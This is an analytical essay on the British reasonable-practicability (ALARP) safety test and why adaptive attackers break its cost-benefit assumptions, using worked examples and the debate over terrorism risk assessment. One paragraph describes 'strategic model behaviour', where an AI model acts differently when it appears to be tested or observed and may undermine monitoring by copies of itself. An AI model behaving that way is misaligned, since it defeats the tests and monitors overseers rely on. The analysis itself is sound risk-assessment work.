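# Reasonable Practicability and Adaptive Adversaries

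## The reasonable-practicability test and its assumptions about accidents

Reasonable practicability is the legal standard that decides how far a British employer must go to protect people from the dangers of its work. It requires a precaution unless the cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers and regulators more often refer to the resulting level of risk, which they call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This is the risk that remains once every precaution the test requires is in place. The person or organisation with the legal duty is called the duty-holder. The standard applies in factories, chemical works and nuclear power stations, and in 2025 Parliament used the same phrase in a law on terrorist attacks on public premises.

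That extension is not straightforward because, unlike rock, steam and steel, terrorists, thieves and hackers watch the safeguards and adapt to them, and an AI model may too. Courts and regulators developed the test for accidents, and how an adversary affects it depends on how it works in those cases.

### From a rock fall to a general duty

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along a mine roadway when material fell from its side and killed him. The encyclopaedia article *Edwards v National Coal Board* attributes the fall to a "glassy slant" in a fireclay wall that had no timber supports. A glassy slant is a hard, slippery layer that does not bind with the material next to it.

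The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The duty was absolute, except that an owner could avoid civil liability by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from an advice charity. In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the quantum of risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble. The owner then had to show a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", as a second digest of *Edwards v National Coal Board* quotes him. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

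Twenty-five years later, Parliament made the idea general in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to protect its employees' health, safety and welfare at work so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 extends the duty to non-employees whom the employer's activities may affect, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. In a prosecution, section 40 requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A duty-holder therefore risks conviction if it cannot support the numbers in its own computation, and this risk matters a good deal when those numbers are hard to know.

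This wording does not confine the duty to accidents. One purpose listed in section 1 of the Act is to prevent people from unlawfully acquiring and using dangerous substances. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, tells its inspectors to consider reasonably foreseeable events and behaviour, including outside events that the duty-holder cannot control but whose consequences it can reduce. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) likewise treats the possibility of harm as enough, if it is reasonably foreseeable. The law can therefore cover deliberate harm, but HSE's worked examples are about explosions, fumes, noise, wet staircases and falls from scaffolding, and its method of calculation suits hazards of that kind.

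### The rule as a sum

HSE regards "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase in the Act, and ALARP, the term risk specialists use, as calling for the same test. Only formal legal documents need the exact statutory words. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a primer for its new staff, distinguishes this test from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure when its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP favours taking the measure even when the costs exceed the benefits, unless they are grossly disproportionate. In HSE's examples, spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is plainly grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

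For the cases in between, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides the costs by the benefits and compares the answer with a "disproportion factor". For a single type of fatal accident, the rule comes to this:

Take the measure unless C > D × B, where B = V × N × (p₀ − p₁) × T.

C is the cost of the measure, including installation, running costs, training, maintenance and unavoidable lost production, less any savings the measure brings. D is the disproportion factor. B is the value of the risk removed, which is the value V of preventing one death, times the number of deaths N in an accident, times the fall in the accident's yearly likelihood from p₀ to p₁, times the T years for which the measure works. A fuller version of B would add injuries, ill health and, at some sites, environmental damage. The duty-holder's ability to pay is not a factor, because HSE wants poor and rich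 companies to face the same standard.

Suppose that the cooling system at a small chemical plant fails about once in 1,000 years, and that the alarm that should prompt operators to shut the process down fails one time in ten. The yearly chance of an explosion that would kill ten people is then 1 in 10,000. An automatic cut-off valve, which also fails one time in ten, would reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000. At an illustrative £2m a death, an explosion costs £20m in lives, so reducing its yearly chance by 9 in 100,000 is worth £1,800 a year, or £36,000 over 20 years without discounting. With a disproportion factor of 10, the plant could have to spend up to £360,000 on the valve.

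The £2m is close to the official figure, if a little low. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 stands for the human loss and the rest for lost output and other financial costs. On that value the ceiling rises to about £407,500. (HSE's checklist still prints a 2003 value of £1,336,800, so anyone who copies its table will understate the benefit by about 40 per cent.)

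The disproportion factor changes the answer much more, and it has the weakest basis of all the inputs. No court has given authoritative guidance on its size, and HSE has declined to write a formula. There are only rules of thumb, which HSE traces in its principles for cost-benefit analysis to its submission to the 1987 Sizewell B Inquiry, on a proposed nuclear power station. Under these rules, the factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In an example with 20 deaths, a factor above 10 is described as unlikely in the checklist. If only workers were near the plant, a factor of 3 would lower the ceiling for the valve to £108,000.

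The factor can also be read as a price. *Interpreting ALARP*, by Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, compares whole designs for a system. A design fails its test if a safer alternative costs less, or costs more but removes enough risk per extra pound. If preventing a death is valued at £2m and the factor is 10, "enough" means preventing at least one expected death for every extra £20m. The threshold is constant, which simplifies the mathematics but departs from HSE's view that the factor should rise with the risk.

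The use of the word "grossly" is now in dispute. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a judge in *Baker v Quantum* (2011) who called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* proposed regulations that would require only what is proportionate. It also proposed that ministers, rather than regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted that nuclear regulation had become overly cautious. Minhinick's legal briefing of the same title reports that the government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but will carry some out by other means. On the proportionality recommendation, Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive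 reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would keep the term and settle its meaning. Either reform would change D without helping anyone to estimate B.

Most of the uncertainty is also in B. Ceilings of this size look small beside ten deaths because the explosion is so unlikely to begin with. If the true starting chance were 1 in 1,000, and the valve still cut it tenfold, the £360,000 would become £3.6m. HSE knows that estimates for rare accidents are rough, so it asks the duty-holder for a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds. HSE says some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A quote of £500,000 for the valve is nearly 14 times the £36,000 benefit, so it fails a test with a limit of 10 times, but it exceeds that limit by a factor of only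 1.4. Unless the duty-holder had already used the most cautious inputs, HSE would not find that a compelling reason to refuse the valve. Discounting matters less, since the 1.5 per cent a year that HSE allows for safety benefits reduces the £36,000 only to about £31,000.

### When good practice replaces the calculation

Most duty-holders never do this calculation. HSE thinks it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice, meaning precautions that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for a known type of risk. Employers, trade unions, trade associations and other government departments discuss these standards with HSE until they reach a consensus. An employer who adopts them still has the legal duty but need not weigh risk against cost again, because the people who agreed the standards have already done so. An employer who prefers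 other precautions must show that they work at least as well. No employer can use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid this requirement, or to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

Common practice is not necessarily good practice, because a whole industry may share a habit that falls short of the law. A few careful companies may do more than the law requires. HSE also expects the standards to become outdated as new technology makes better protection affordable or new knowledge changes the estimate of the danger.

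Existing standards may not fully cover a new technology, a complex site or an unusual combination of hazards. The duty-holder should then follow good practice as far as it applies, ask what more it could do, and compare the extra risk reduction with the extra sacrifice. Common sense and professional judgement are often enough for this comparison. A full cost-benefit analysis is for high hazards and for new technology with potentially serious consequences, and even there it is one consideration among several. If several options are reasonably practicable, the duty-holder must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and would reduce the risk nearly as much.

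Good practice works as a shortcut for weighing risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it because what held up a roadway last year will probably hold up a similar one next year. An adversary can make this shortcut unreliable, as well as the full calculation, since attackers can also learn what to expect from a published standard.

### Five assumptions behind the sum

The £360,000 figure for the valve depends on five assumptions: the likelihood of harm does not respond to the safeguard, the risk removed does not reappear elsewhere, layers of protection fail independently, protection wears out at a known rate, and the hazard does not affect the evidence about it. HSE does not list them in this form, but its method requires each assumption to hold, or a correction where it fails.

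The calculation assumes that the likelihood of a cooling failure stays at once in 1,000 years after the plant fits the valve. This is reasonable because the valve does not wear out the pump. If fitting the valve made cooling failures ten times as frequent, the yearly chance of an explosion would return to 1 in 10,000, and the valve would not reduce the risk. Analysts disagree about whether anyone can estimate the likelihood of a deliberate attack well enough to use in such a calculation.

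HSE takes account of risk that a safety measure moves elsewhere. If a fan that draws fumes out of a workshop blows them at the neighbours, HSE subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the benefit to the workers. Where the new danger is of a different kind, as when scaffolders risk a fall while putting up a screen to protect passers-by, the duty-holder must control that danger separately. Menon and colleagues give the example of a submarine, where a measure against fire may raise the risk of drowning. If half of the risk that the valve removes turned up in another part of the plant, its benefit would fall to £900 a year and the ceiling to £180,000. The correction is easy as long as somebody can find out where the risk went, as they can with fumes, which follow the wind.

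Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently. One in 1,000 times one in ten times one in ten gives 1 in 100,000, but only if the valve is no more likely to fail when the alarm fails. Suppose instead that the two share a power supply, and that its loss, which disables both, causes a quarter of the alarm's failures. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The valve then fails in about a third of the cases where the plant needs it, the yearly chance of an explosion is about 1 in 31,000, and the ceiling drops to £270,000. When Menon and colleagues analysed real safety arguments from several industries, they found the related mistake of claiming that a whole system is ALARP because each hazard, taken alone, is ALARP. This does not follow if hazards or safeguards depend on one another. For example, an operator's attention may protect adequately against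 any one of several emergencies but provide no protection if they happen together.

T in the formula is how long the measure keeps working. HSE observes that the costs of a measure tend to fall at the start, while the benefits are likely to be fairly constant from year to year. Constant benefits are a fair assumption for a valve with a maintenance schedule, because metal corrodes and seals harden at rates that engineers can measure, and a replacement restores the protection. If the valve stopped working after five years and nobody noticed, its benefit would be £9,000 instead of £36,000, and the ceiling would be £90,000. Menon and colleagues point out that the HSE and nuclear guidance they reviewed did not explicitly deal with risk that varies over a system's life.

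The last assumption, that the hazard does not influence the evidence about it, is the easiest to overlook because nobody has reason to doubt it with machinery. The figure of one failure in ten comes from tests and service records. A test bench may be cleaner or cooler than the plant, which is a known problem, but the valve does not perform better because an inspector is present, so more tests bring the estimate closer to the truth. Cautious inputs and sensitivity analysis deal with evidence that is thin but has not been selected to mislead. If the hazard could influence the results, further testing might only make the duty-holder more confident in a wrong number.

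No real plant satisfies all five assumptions exactly. Accident analysts accept this because the departures are mostly stable. For example, analysts can estimate how often a shared power supply fails, and that rate stays the same while engineers redesign the wiring.

### Random failure, human error, attack and strategy

How far the assumptions hold depends on what causes the harm, and in particular on whether the cause responds to the safeguard.

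The test is best suited to random failures. The glassy slant that killed Edwards was hidden, but timber supports in that roadway would not have made a collapse in another more likely.

The test's assumptions hold less well for human error, because people respond to safeguards. Operators who trust an automatic valve may pay less attention to the pump, and users have a reason to remove a guard that slows a machine down. HSE's reference to foreseeable behaviour covers these responses. But the operator who removes the guard wants to finish the job, and the injury is a side effect. The behaviour is common enough to observe and count, and better design or closer supervision usually reduces it, so the calculation still works with adjusted numbers.

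An adaptive adversary is an attacker who observes or probes safeguards and changes target, method or timing in response. Such an attacker can undermine all five assumptions at once. They might learn of the valve and target the plant next door instead, look for the power supply that the valve and the alarm share, or wait until the maintenance budget runs out, while keeping their preparations out of the records the duty-holder uses to estimate the threat. Adaptation, rather than malice, is what undermines the calculation. A vandal who throws stones at the nearest window is malicious, but an insurer can treat the broken windows much like hail damage. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug have no intent, but they still violate the assumption that protection stays steady.

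Strategic model behaviour is the newest of the four and the least like the others. The term covers cases where an AI model acts differently according to whether it appears to be under test or observation, in a way that serves some aim. It excludes much of the harm involving AI. A model that gives wrong answers at a steady rate resembles an unreliable valve, and a criminal who uses a model to plan a break-in is an adaptive adversary with a new tool. Strategic behaviour most directly undermines the assumption about evidence, because the model responds to the tests that should reveal its failure rate. The other four assumptions can also fail if the model can learn how its safeguards work or if the duty-holder relies on copies of the same model to monitor it.

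## Estimating the likelihood of a deliberate attack

The cooling system's starting likelihood of one failure in 1,000 years could come from service records. There are no comparable records of attacks on a particular chemical plant. Most plants have never been attacked, and potential attackers choose whether, where and when to act. American officials still wanted such likelihoods after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they borrowed a method from nuclear safety to estimate them. Between 2008 and 2011, risk analysts argued in print over whether the method still worked when the hazard was a person who could think.

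### From reactors to bioterrorism

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk from the probabilities and consequences of chains of events, usually with an event tree. An analyst starts with an event such as a burst pipe in a reactor and draws a branch for each thing that could happen next. For example, the emergency pump starts or fails to start, and the containment holds or leaks. Each branch has a probability that depends on the branches before it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the likelihood of that scenario, then multiplies each likelihood by the scenario's harm and adds up the results to get the expected harm.

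For terrorism, analysts often compress the tree into three factors. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write the product as

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C.

P(A), the threat, is the probability of an attack. P(S | A), the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs. C, the consequence, is the loss from a successful attack. Suppose a site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, one attack in four would succeed, and a successful attack would kill 20 people. The risk is then 0.005 deaths a year. A fence that halves the attackers' chance of success would prevent 0.0025 deaths a year, worth £5,000 a year at £2m a death, and a duty-holder could enter that figure in the ALARP calculation. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) proposed a framework of this kind for infrastructure,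 which assesses consequences, vulnerability and threat likelihood and then uses them in a benefit-cost analysis.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the full tree for biological weapons. A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess the threat regularly, and the National Academies date the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment to January 2006. DHS then asked the National Research Council, an arm of the Academies, to review the assessment. One chapter of that review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains how the tree worked.

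The event tree had 17 stages. The first covered how often terrorists start an attack. Later stages covered their choice among eight types of target, 28 biological agents and nine ways of spreading them, followed by production, transport and detection. At five stages, the authorities had a chance to stop or detect the attack. The other twelve were the attacker's decisions, but experts gave every option a probability, much as a reactor analyst would for a pump failure. The tree for a single agent could have as many as 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and ended in tens of thousands of deaths or more.

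DHS reported the results as a ranking. It divided each agent's expected deaths by an undisclosed constant so that the shares added up to one. The reviewers pointed out that if better alarms and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent to a third, no figure in the ranking would change. The ranking therefore can't be used in the ALARP calculation, which needs absolute numbers. Ezell and colleagues, who defend the method, agree that experts find it very difficult to give absolute probabilities of attack and easier to make comparisons. An intelligence analyst may be able to say whether a "dirty bomb" is likelier than an improvised nuclear device without having a yearly figure for either. Such a comparison helps a duty-holder decide which attack to worry about first, but not whether £100,000 is too much to spend on a fence.

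### Three factors that depend on one another

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the product formula leaves out correlations between its factors, gives risks that cannot be added across targets, cannot show where money would do the most good, and depends on ambiguous numbers.

The correlations matter because attackers can choose their moment. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose this chance is equally likely each day to be any value between 0 and 1, as guards tire and gates break. An inspector who visits on random days will find an average vulnerability of 0.5. But an attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.5 succeeds 75% of the time, and one who waits for at least 0.9 succeeds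 95% of the time. The product formula still holds, because P(S | A) means the chance of success on the days when attacks occur. However, no inspection of the site can find that number, because it depends on the attacker's threshold.

Cox's objection to adding up risks has less to do with attackers. If two electricity substations back each other up, losing one does little harm but losing both causes a blackout, so an analyst who scores them separately will miss the danger. The same problem arises with a storm that hits both, and a competent accident analyst would model the link between them. An analyst could therefore meet this objection by including the link in the tree.

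### Choices treated as chances

Improving the tree in the DHS model would not answer the main objection in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). In the chapter on the tree, the reviewers argued that the probabilities of an adversary's actions should be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". Experts who supply such a probability directly must work through the attacker's whole decision in their heads, and the reviewers saw no evidence that the experts had done this. They also noted that the model's probability of terrorists choosing an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that the agent was far more effective than previously thought.

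Experts who spread their probabilities across many possible attacks can greatly underestimate the expected toll. Eight targets, 28 agents and nine ways of spreading them make 2,016 combinations. If one combination would kill 10,000 people and each of the others ten, experts who spread their probabilities evenly would expect an attack to kill about 15 people. If the attacker wants the highest toll and can identify the worst combination, the expected toll is 10,000. Real experts would not spread their probabilities evenly, but to get near 10,000 they would have to put almost all the probability on the worst combination. They would have no reason to do that unless they had already worked out the attacker's plan.

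In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the reviewers (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) used the attacks of 11 September to make the argument. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This slightly misplaces the fault, which lies in treating the choice of branch as random when the attacker will take whichever branch looks best. Small probabilities on single branches do no harm if the analyst adds up all the branches, and an attack may really have been improbable on the evidence available beforehand.

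The reviewers also objected to a fixed rate of attack. They expected every probability in the tree to change after any detected attack, so analysts would have to re-estimate many of them. HSE's calculation depends on a fixed rate too.

An adversary's ability to choose also changes where money should go. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, distinguish probabilistic uncertainty, which comes from chance, from strategic uncertainty, which comes from an adversary. They worked out how best to divide a limited budget among several sites under each. The best policy is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect when the uncertainty is probabilistic, but to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the uncertainty is strategic.

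For example, suppose that an attack would kill 100 people at one site and 60 at another, and that each £1m of protection saves ten lives at the first and five at the second. If each site is equally likely to be attacked, a defender with £7m should spend it all on the first, which leaves losses of 30 and 60 and an average of 45. But an attacker who wants the highest toll will then attack the second site and kill 60. Spending £5m on the first and £2m on the second makes the loss 50 at either site, which lowers the worst case from 60 but raises the average from 45. Golany and colleagues found that the common practice of dividing money in proportion to the loss at stake is best neither when the target is random nor when the attacker chooses it to do the most harm. Here it would leave an average of about 52 and a worst case of about 56.

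### What the attacker knows

In that example, the attacker and the defender know the same facts. Brown and Cox were more concerned with attackers who know something the defender does not, or who know what the defender thinks.

*Reasonable Practicability and Adaptive Adversaries* first considers an attacker who learns the defender's estimates. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult, and choose the third. The attack the experts ranked first will then have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might copy whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one. Both cases require the attacker to see or guess the ranking, so keeping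 it secret might prevent them.

Secrecy would not help in their next example. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. If either plan succeeds against an undefended target, one million people die. The defender can protect heavily against one plan or lightly against both. Heavy protection would reduce the deaths from a successful attack using that plan to 100,000, while light protection would reduce them to 200,000 for either plan. The attacker cares only about succeeding, regardless of how many people die.

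A conventional analyst predicts that the attacker will choose plan B and defends heavily against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries plan A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Heavy defence against B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while light defence against both plans saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

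Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and prefers A if both would work. Their figures imply the following expected deaths for each defence:

| Defence | Attacker can research neither plan | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
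| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Heavy defence against B is best if the attacker has to guess, but it leads to three times as many deaths as the analyst expected if the attacker can research B, and nearly six times as many if the attacker can research both plans. A defender who does not know what the attacker can research has no single correct probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here is light defence against both. However, if the attacker can research neither plan, this choice leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than heavy defence against B.

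Research matters only if it could change the attacker's choice. If it could only move B's chance of success to 40 or 80 per cent and A's to 25 or 35, the attacker would pick B regardless, and the conventional analyst would be right.

These numbers do not support Brown and Cox's claim that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans and so abandons attacks that would fail. The probability of an attack does fall from 100 to 72 per cent, but every remaining attack succeeds. Without a defence, the expected toll is therefore 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker has to guess.

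Their last example is about learning from past attacks. The defender has records of two types of attack, but does not know that some of the attackers were an elite and the rest ordinary members. These are Brown and Cox's invented figures:

| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
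| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as likely as type A to succeed for either kind of attacker, but the defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that type A is four times as likely to succeed. Type A has the higher overall success rate because the elite nearly always used it, an example of Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens the defences against type A and the attackers move to type B, Brown and Cox expect each group's success rate to roughly double.

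The example does not explain why the elite used type B only 11 times in 1,011 if they knew it was so much easier. Perhaps they chose 11 unusually favourable occasions, as the patient attacker would, and their 91 per cent success rate would fall once they used type B regularly. The table therefore proves that a record of successes and failures can mislead a defender about the effect of a safeguard, but it does not establish the size of that effect or even its direction.

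### The case for attack probabilities

Ezell and colleagues published their defence in answer to the National Research Council, before Brown and Cox's article appeared. Their argument starts from the view, quoted from the nuclear risk analyst George Apostolakis, that probability is always a "measure of degree of belief". When an engineer says that a pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the figure describes what the engineer knows about the pump. An intelligence analyst's figure for an attack likewise describes what the analyst knows about the attackers. Card players can bet sensibly without seeing their opponents' hands, and the analyst's figure can likewise be meaningful even if someone else knows more.

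On this view, the analyst treats an attacker's ability to adapt as one more factor to take into account. The analyst estimates probabilities conditional on the present defences and the attackers' present motives and capabilities, then estimates them again when the defences change. For example, Ezell and colleagues cite an assessment that countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from firing them at airliners. They conclude that there is "no fundamental difference" between this kind of conditioning and that used for natural or engineered systems.

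They also ask what would replace the numbers. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". State Department officials took this to mean a probability far below the 65 per cent that Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, had in mind. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, a disagreement that the wording had hidden.

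A department that spends 90% of its money on airports and 10% on ports has judged where attacks are likely and how much protection would help, even if nobody writes that judgment down. If the department states its estimates as figures, critics can at least correct them.

In its technical review of the council's draft, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored the attackers' intelligence. Its analysts had discussed the terrorists' objectives and decisions before giving their probabilities, and one of the council's reviewers, Stephen Pollock, had said at a meeting that an expert could do this. DHS also rejected calculating the attacker's most damaging choice. Even the US government, after a decade of work on modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so terrorists were unlikely to know which early decisions would lead to the highest toll. An assessment that assumes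 a perfectly informed attacker becomes a plan for the worst case. Predicting what terrorists will do requires knowing what consequences they expect, and analysts have little information about that.

Ezell and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about reassessment. The defender can rarely tell whether the attackers have noticed a new defence, or whether it has changed their plans. They therefore suggest showing decision-makers the revised risk alongside the baseline.

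### Which points survive

Ezell and a colleague objected to Brown and Cox's article in a letter. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they do not have. They answered the complaint that their examples were toys by saying that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that expert probabilities for political events and conflicts tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell had pointed to an American crisis-warning programme that aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that a naive model could nearly reach that target by relying on what had happened in the previous period, though such a model misses every new conflict.

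Ezell and colleagues have the better argument about the nature of probability. Brown and Cox's own figure of 576,000 lives is based on a defender who does not know what the attacker's research will show but gives one result a 60 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent. Those probabilities are conditional on the defender's knowledge. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers may learn, and object to experts who skip this step. *Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists*, an article on water systems, goes further and treats terrorist acts as unique events to which nobody can assign probabilities. But the defender in Brown and Cox's example can assign them, provided somebody knows what research the attacker could do.

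The claim of "no fundamental difference" is harder to defend when the analyst has to evaluate a safeguard. An engineer can fit the cut-off valve and keep the old estimate for the pump, but fitting a lock may change both P(A) and P(S | A), at this site and perhaps at others, depending on what the attackers can see. Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, also treats the threat and the state of the target as interdependent. Ezell and colleagues concede that probabilities need reassessment, and that it is "next to impossible" to determine whether attackers are aware of a new defence. If so, the analyst often cannot supply one number for the safeguard's benefit. In Brown and Cox's first table of choices, heavy defence against B could leave from 60,000 to 342,000 expected deaths, depending on research opportunities that the defender may not know about.

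The toy examples refute the general claim that the product formula is a reliable guide to spending, but they don't show how often it misleads in practice. DHS reported that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, and bioterrorist attacks have been too rare to check either. The alternatives are hard to check for the same reason. Brown and Cox complain that nobody has shown the product formula to beat chance, yet they offer no record of successful predictions for their own approach, although it has the advantage of depending less on prediction.

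Experts' poor record in forecasting wars is a reason to distrust any confident figure for P(A). Similar inaccuracy could also affect estimates of rare accidents. Even a perfectly calibrated expert, however, would still face the problem that attackers respond to the safeguard.

### Two doors

In a simpler example, a building has two doors, exactly one of which is defective. An intruder can get in only through the defective door, and the owner does not know which one it is. An attacker who picks a door at random gets in half the time, while one who first scouts the building to find the defective door always gets in.

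The owner can afford to reinforce one door and picks it at random. Half the time this repairs the defective door and nobody gets in; otherwise it strengthens the sound door and changes nothing. The blind attacker's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the scout's falls from 1 to 0.5. An analyst who assumes a blind attacker when the real one scouts will underestimate both the risk and the benefit of reinforcement by half.

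For the ALARP calculation, suppose that an attack on the building has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and that a successful one would cause ten deaths, again valued at £20m in total. Against a blind attacker, reinforcing a door is worth £500 a year, or £10,000 over 20 years without discounting. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner must spend up to £100,000. Against a scout, the benefit doubles and the limit rises to £200,000. If the work costs £150,000, an analyst who wrongly assumes a blind attacker lets the owner refuse a precaution that the test requires. HSE's rules of thumb also allow a lower factor for lower risks to the public, so an analyst who underestimates the risk may choose too small a factor as well.

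If every attacker scouted, using a factor of 20 instead of 10 would correct this. Suppose instead that the attacker has not found the defect and can see only which door has new steel. This attacker tries the other door, which is equally likely to have the defect, so the attack succeeds half the time, as it did before the work. Attackers who switch routes in this way can cancel a safeguard's benefit altogether. The conventional estimate still gives a limit of £100,000, and doubling the factor raises it to £200,000, even though the new steel saves nobody.

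A larger disproportion factor can correct an error whose direction and rough size are known, such as a consistent underestimate by half. With deliberate attacks, the error depends on the attacker, so the same reinforced door can be worth twice the estimate against one attacker and nothing against another. In the example of the elite and ordinary attackers, the defender calculates a benefit from strengthening the defences against type A, but doing so may increase the number of successful attacks. A larger factor would then strengthen the duty to adopt a measure that may make things worse.

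A sensitivity analysis, HSE's usual remedy for uncertain inputs, can miss this too. If the analyst divides or multiplies the yearly chance of attack by three, the limit for the door ranges from about £33,000 to £300,000 but never reaches zero. To see that the limit could be zero, the analyst has to vary what the attacker knows about the doors.

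## The benefit of a safeguard when attackers can switch

Displacement is the movement of attacks to another target, method or time after someone installs a safeguard, as when an attacker sees new steel on one door and tries the other. It lowers the safeguard's benefit, but attackers can also respond in ways that raise it. Some give up altogether, which is what deterrence means here. (Crime researchers often use the word for any fall in attacks at the protected target, even if the attacks have only moved.) Others avoid unprotected targets too, perhaps because they cannot tell which targets are protected. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefit.

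All three affect the "risk removed" side of the ALARP sum. For attacks, the analyst has to add up the product formula over every target or route that the attackers might use, before and after the safeguard:

Yearly benefit = L × [sum of (a₀ × s₀) − sum of (a₁ × s₁)].

L is the loss from a successful attack, a is the yearly rate of attacks on each target, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the safeguard is added. A lock lowers s at one target. Deterrence lowers the total number of attacks, displacement lowers a at the locked target and raises it elsewhere, and diffusion lowers a at targets without locks. An analyst who assumes that a stays the same at every target may overestimate or underestimate the benefit.

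### Two routes into one site

Suppose a site expects 0.1 attacks a year and a successful attack costs £10m. Attackers can use route A, where they succeed 60 per cent of the time, or route B, where they succeed 50 per cent of the time. Attackers know these odds, so they all use route A, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × £10m = £600,000 a year. A safeguard on either route would cut the chance of success on that route to 10 per cent and cost £200,000 a year.

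If attackers keep using route A, as a static estimate assumes, safeguard A lowers the expected loss to £100,000 a year, a benefit of £500,000. If they switch to route B, the loss falls only to £500,000, and the benefit is £100,000. Safeguard B alone is worth nothing, because nobody was using route B. With both safeguards, attackers succeed 10 per cent of the time on either route, so the pair is worth £500,000 a year.

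| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit if attackers switch | Most the duty-holder must spend, factor of 1 | Most the duty-holder must spend, factor of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A alone | £200,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| B alone | £200,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| A and B | £400,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £1,500,000 |

Deterrence would improve these figures. If half of the attackers gave up when they saw safeguard A and the other half switched to route B, the safeguard would be worth £350,000. If the other half kept to route A instead, it would be worth £550,000, which is more than the static estimate.

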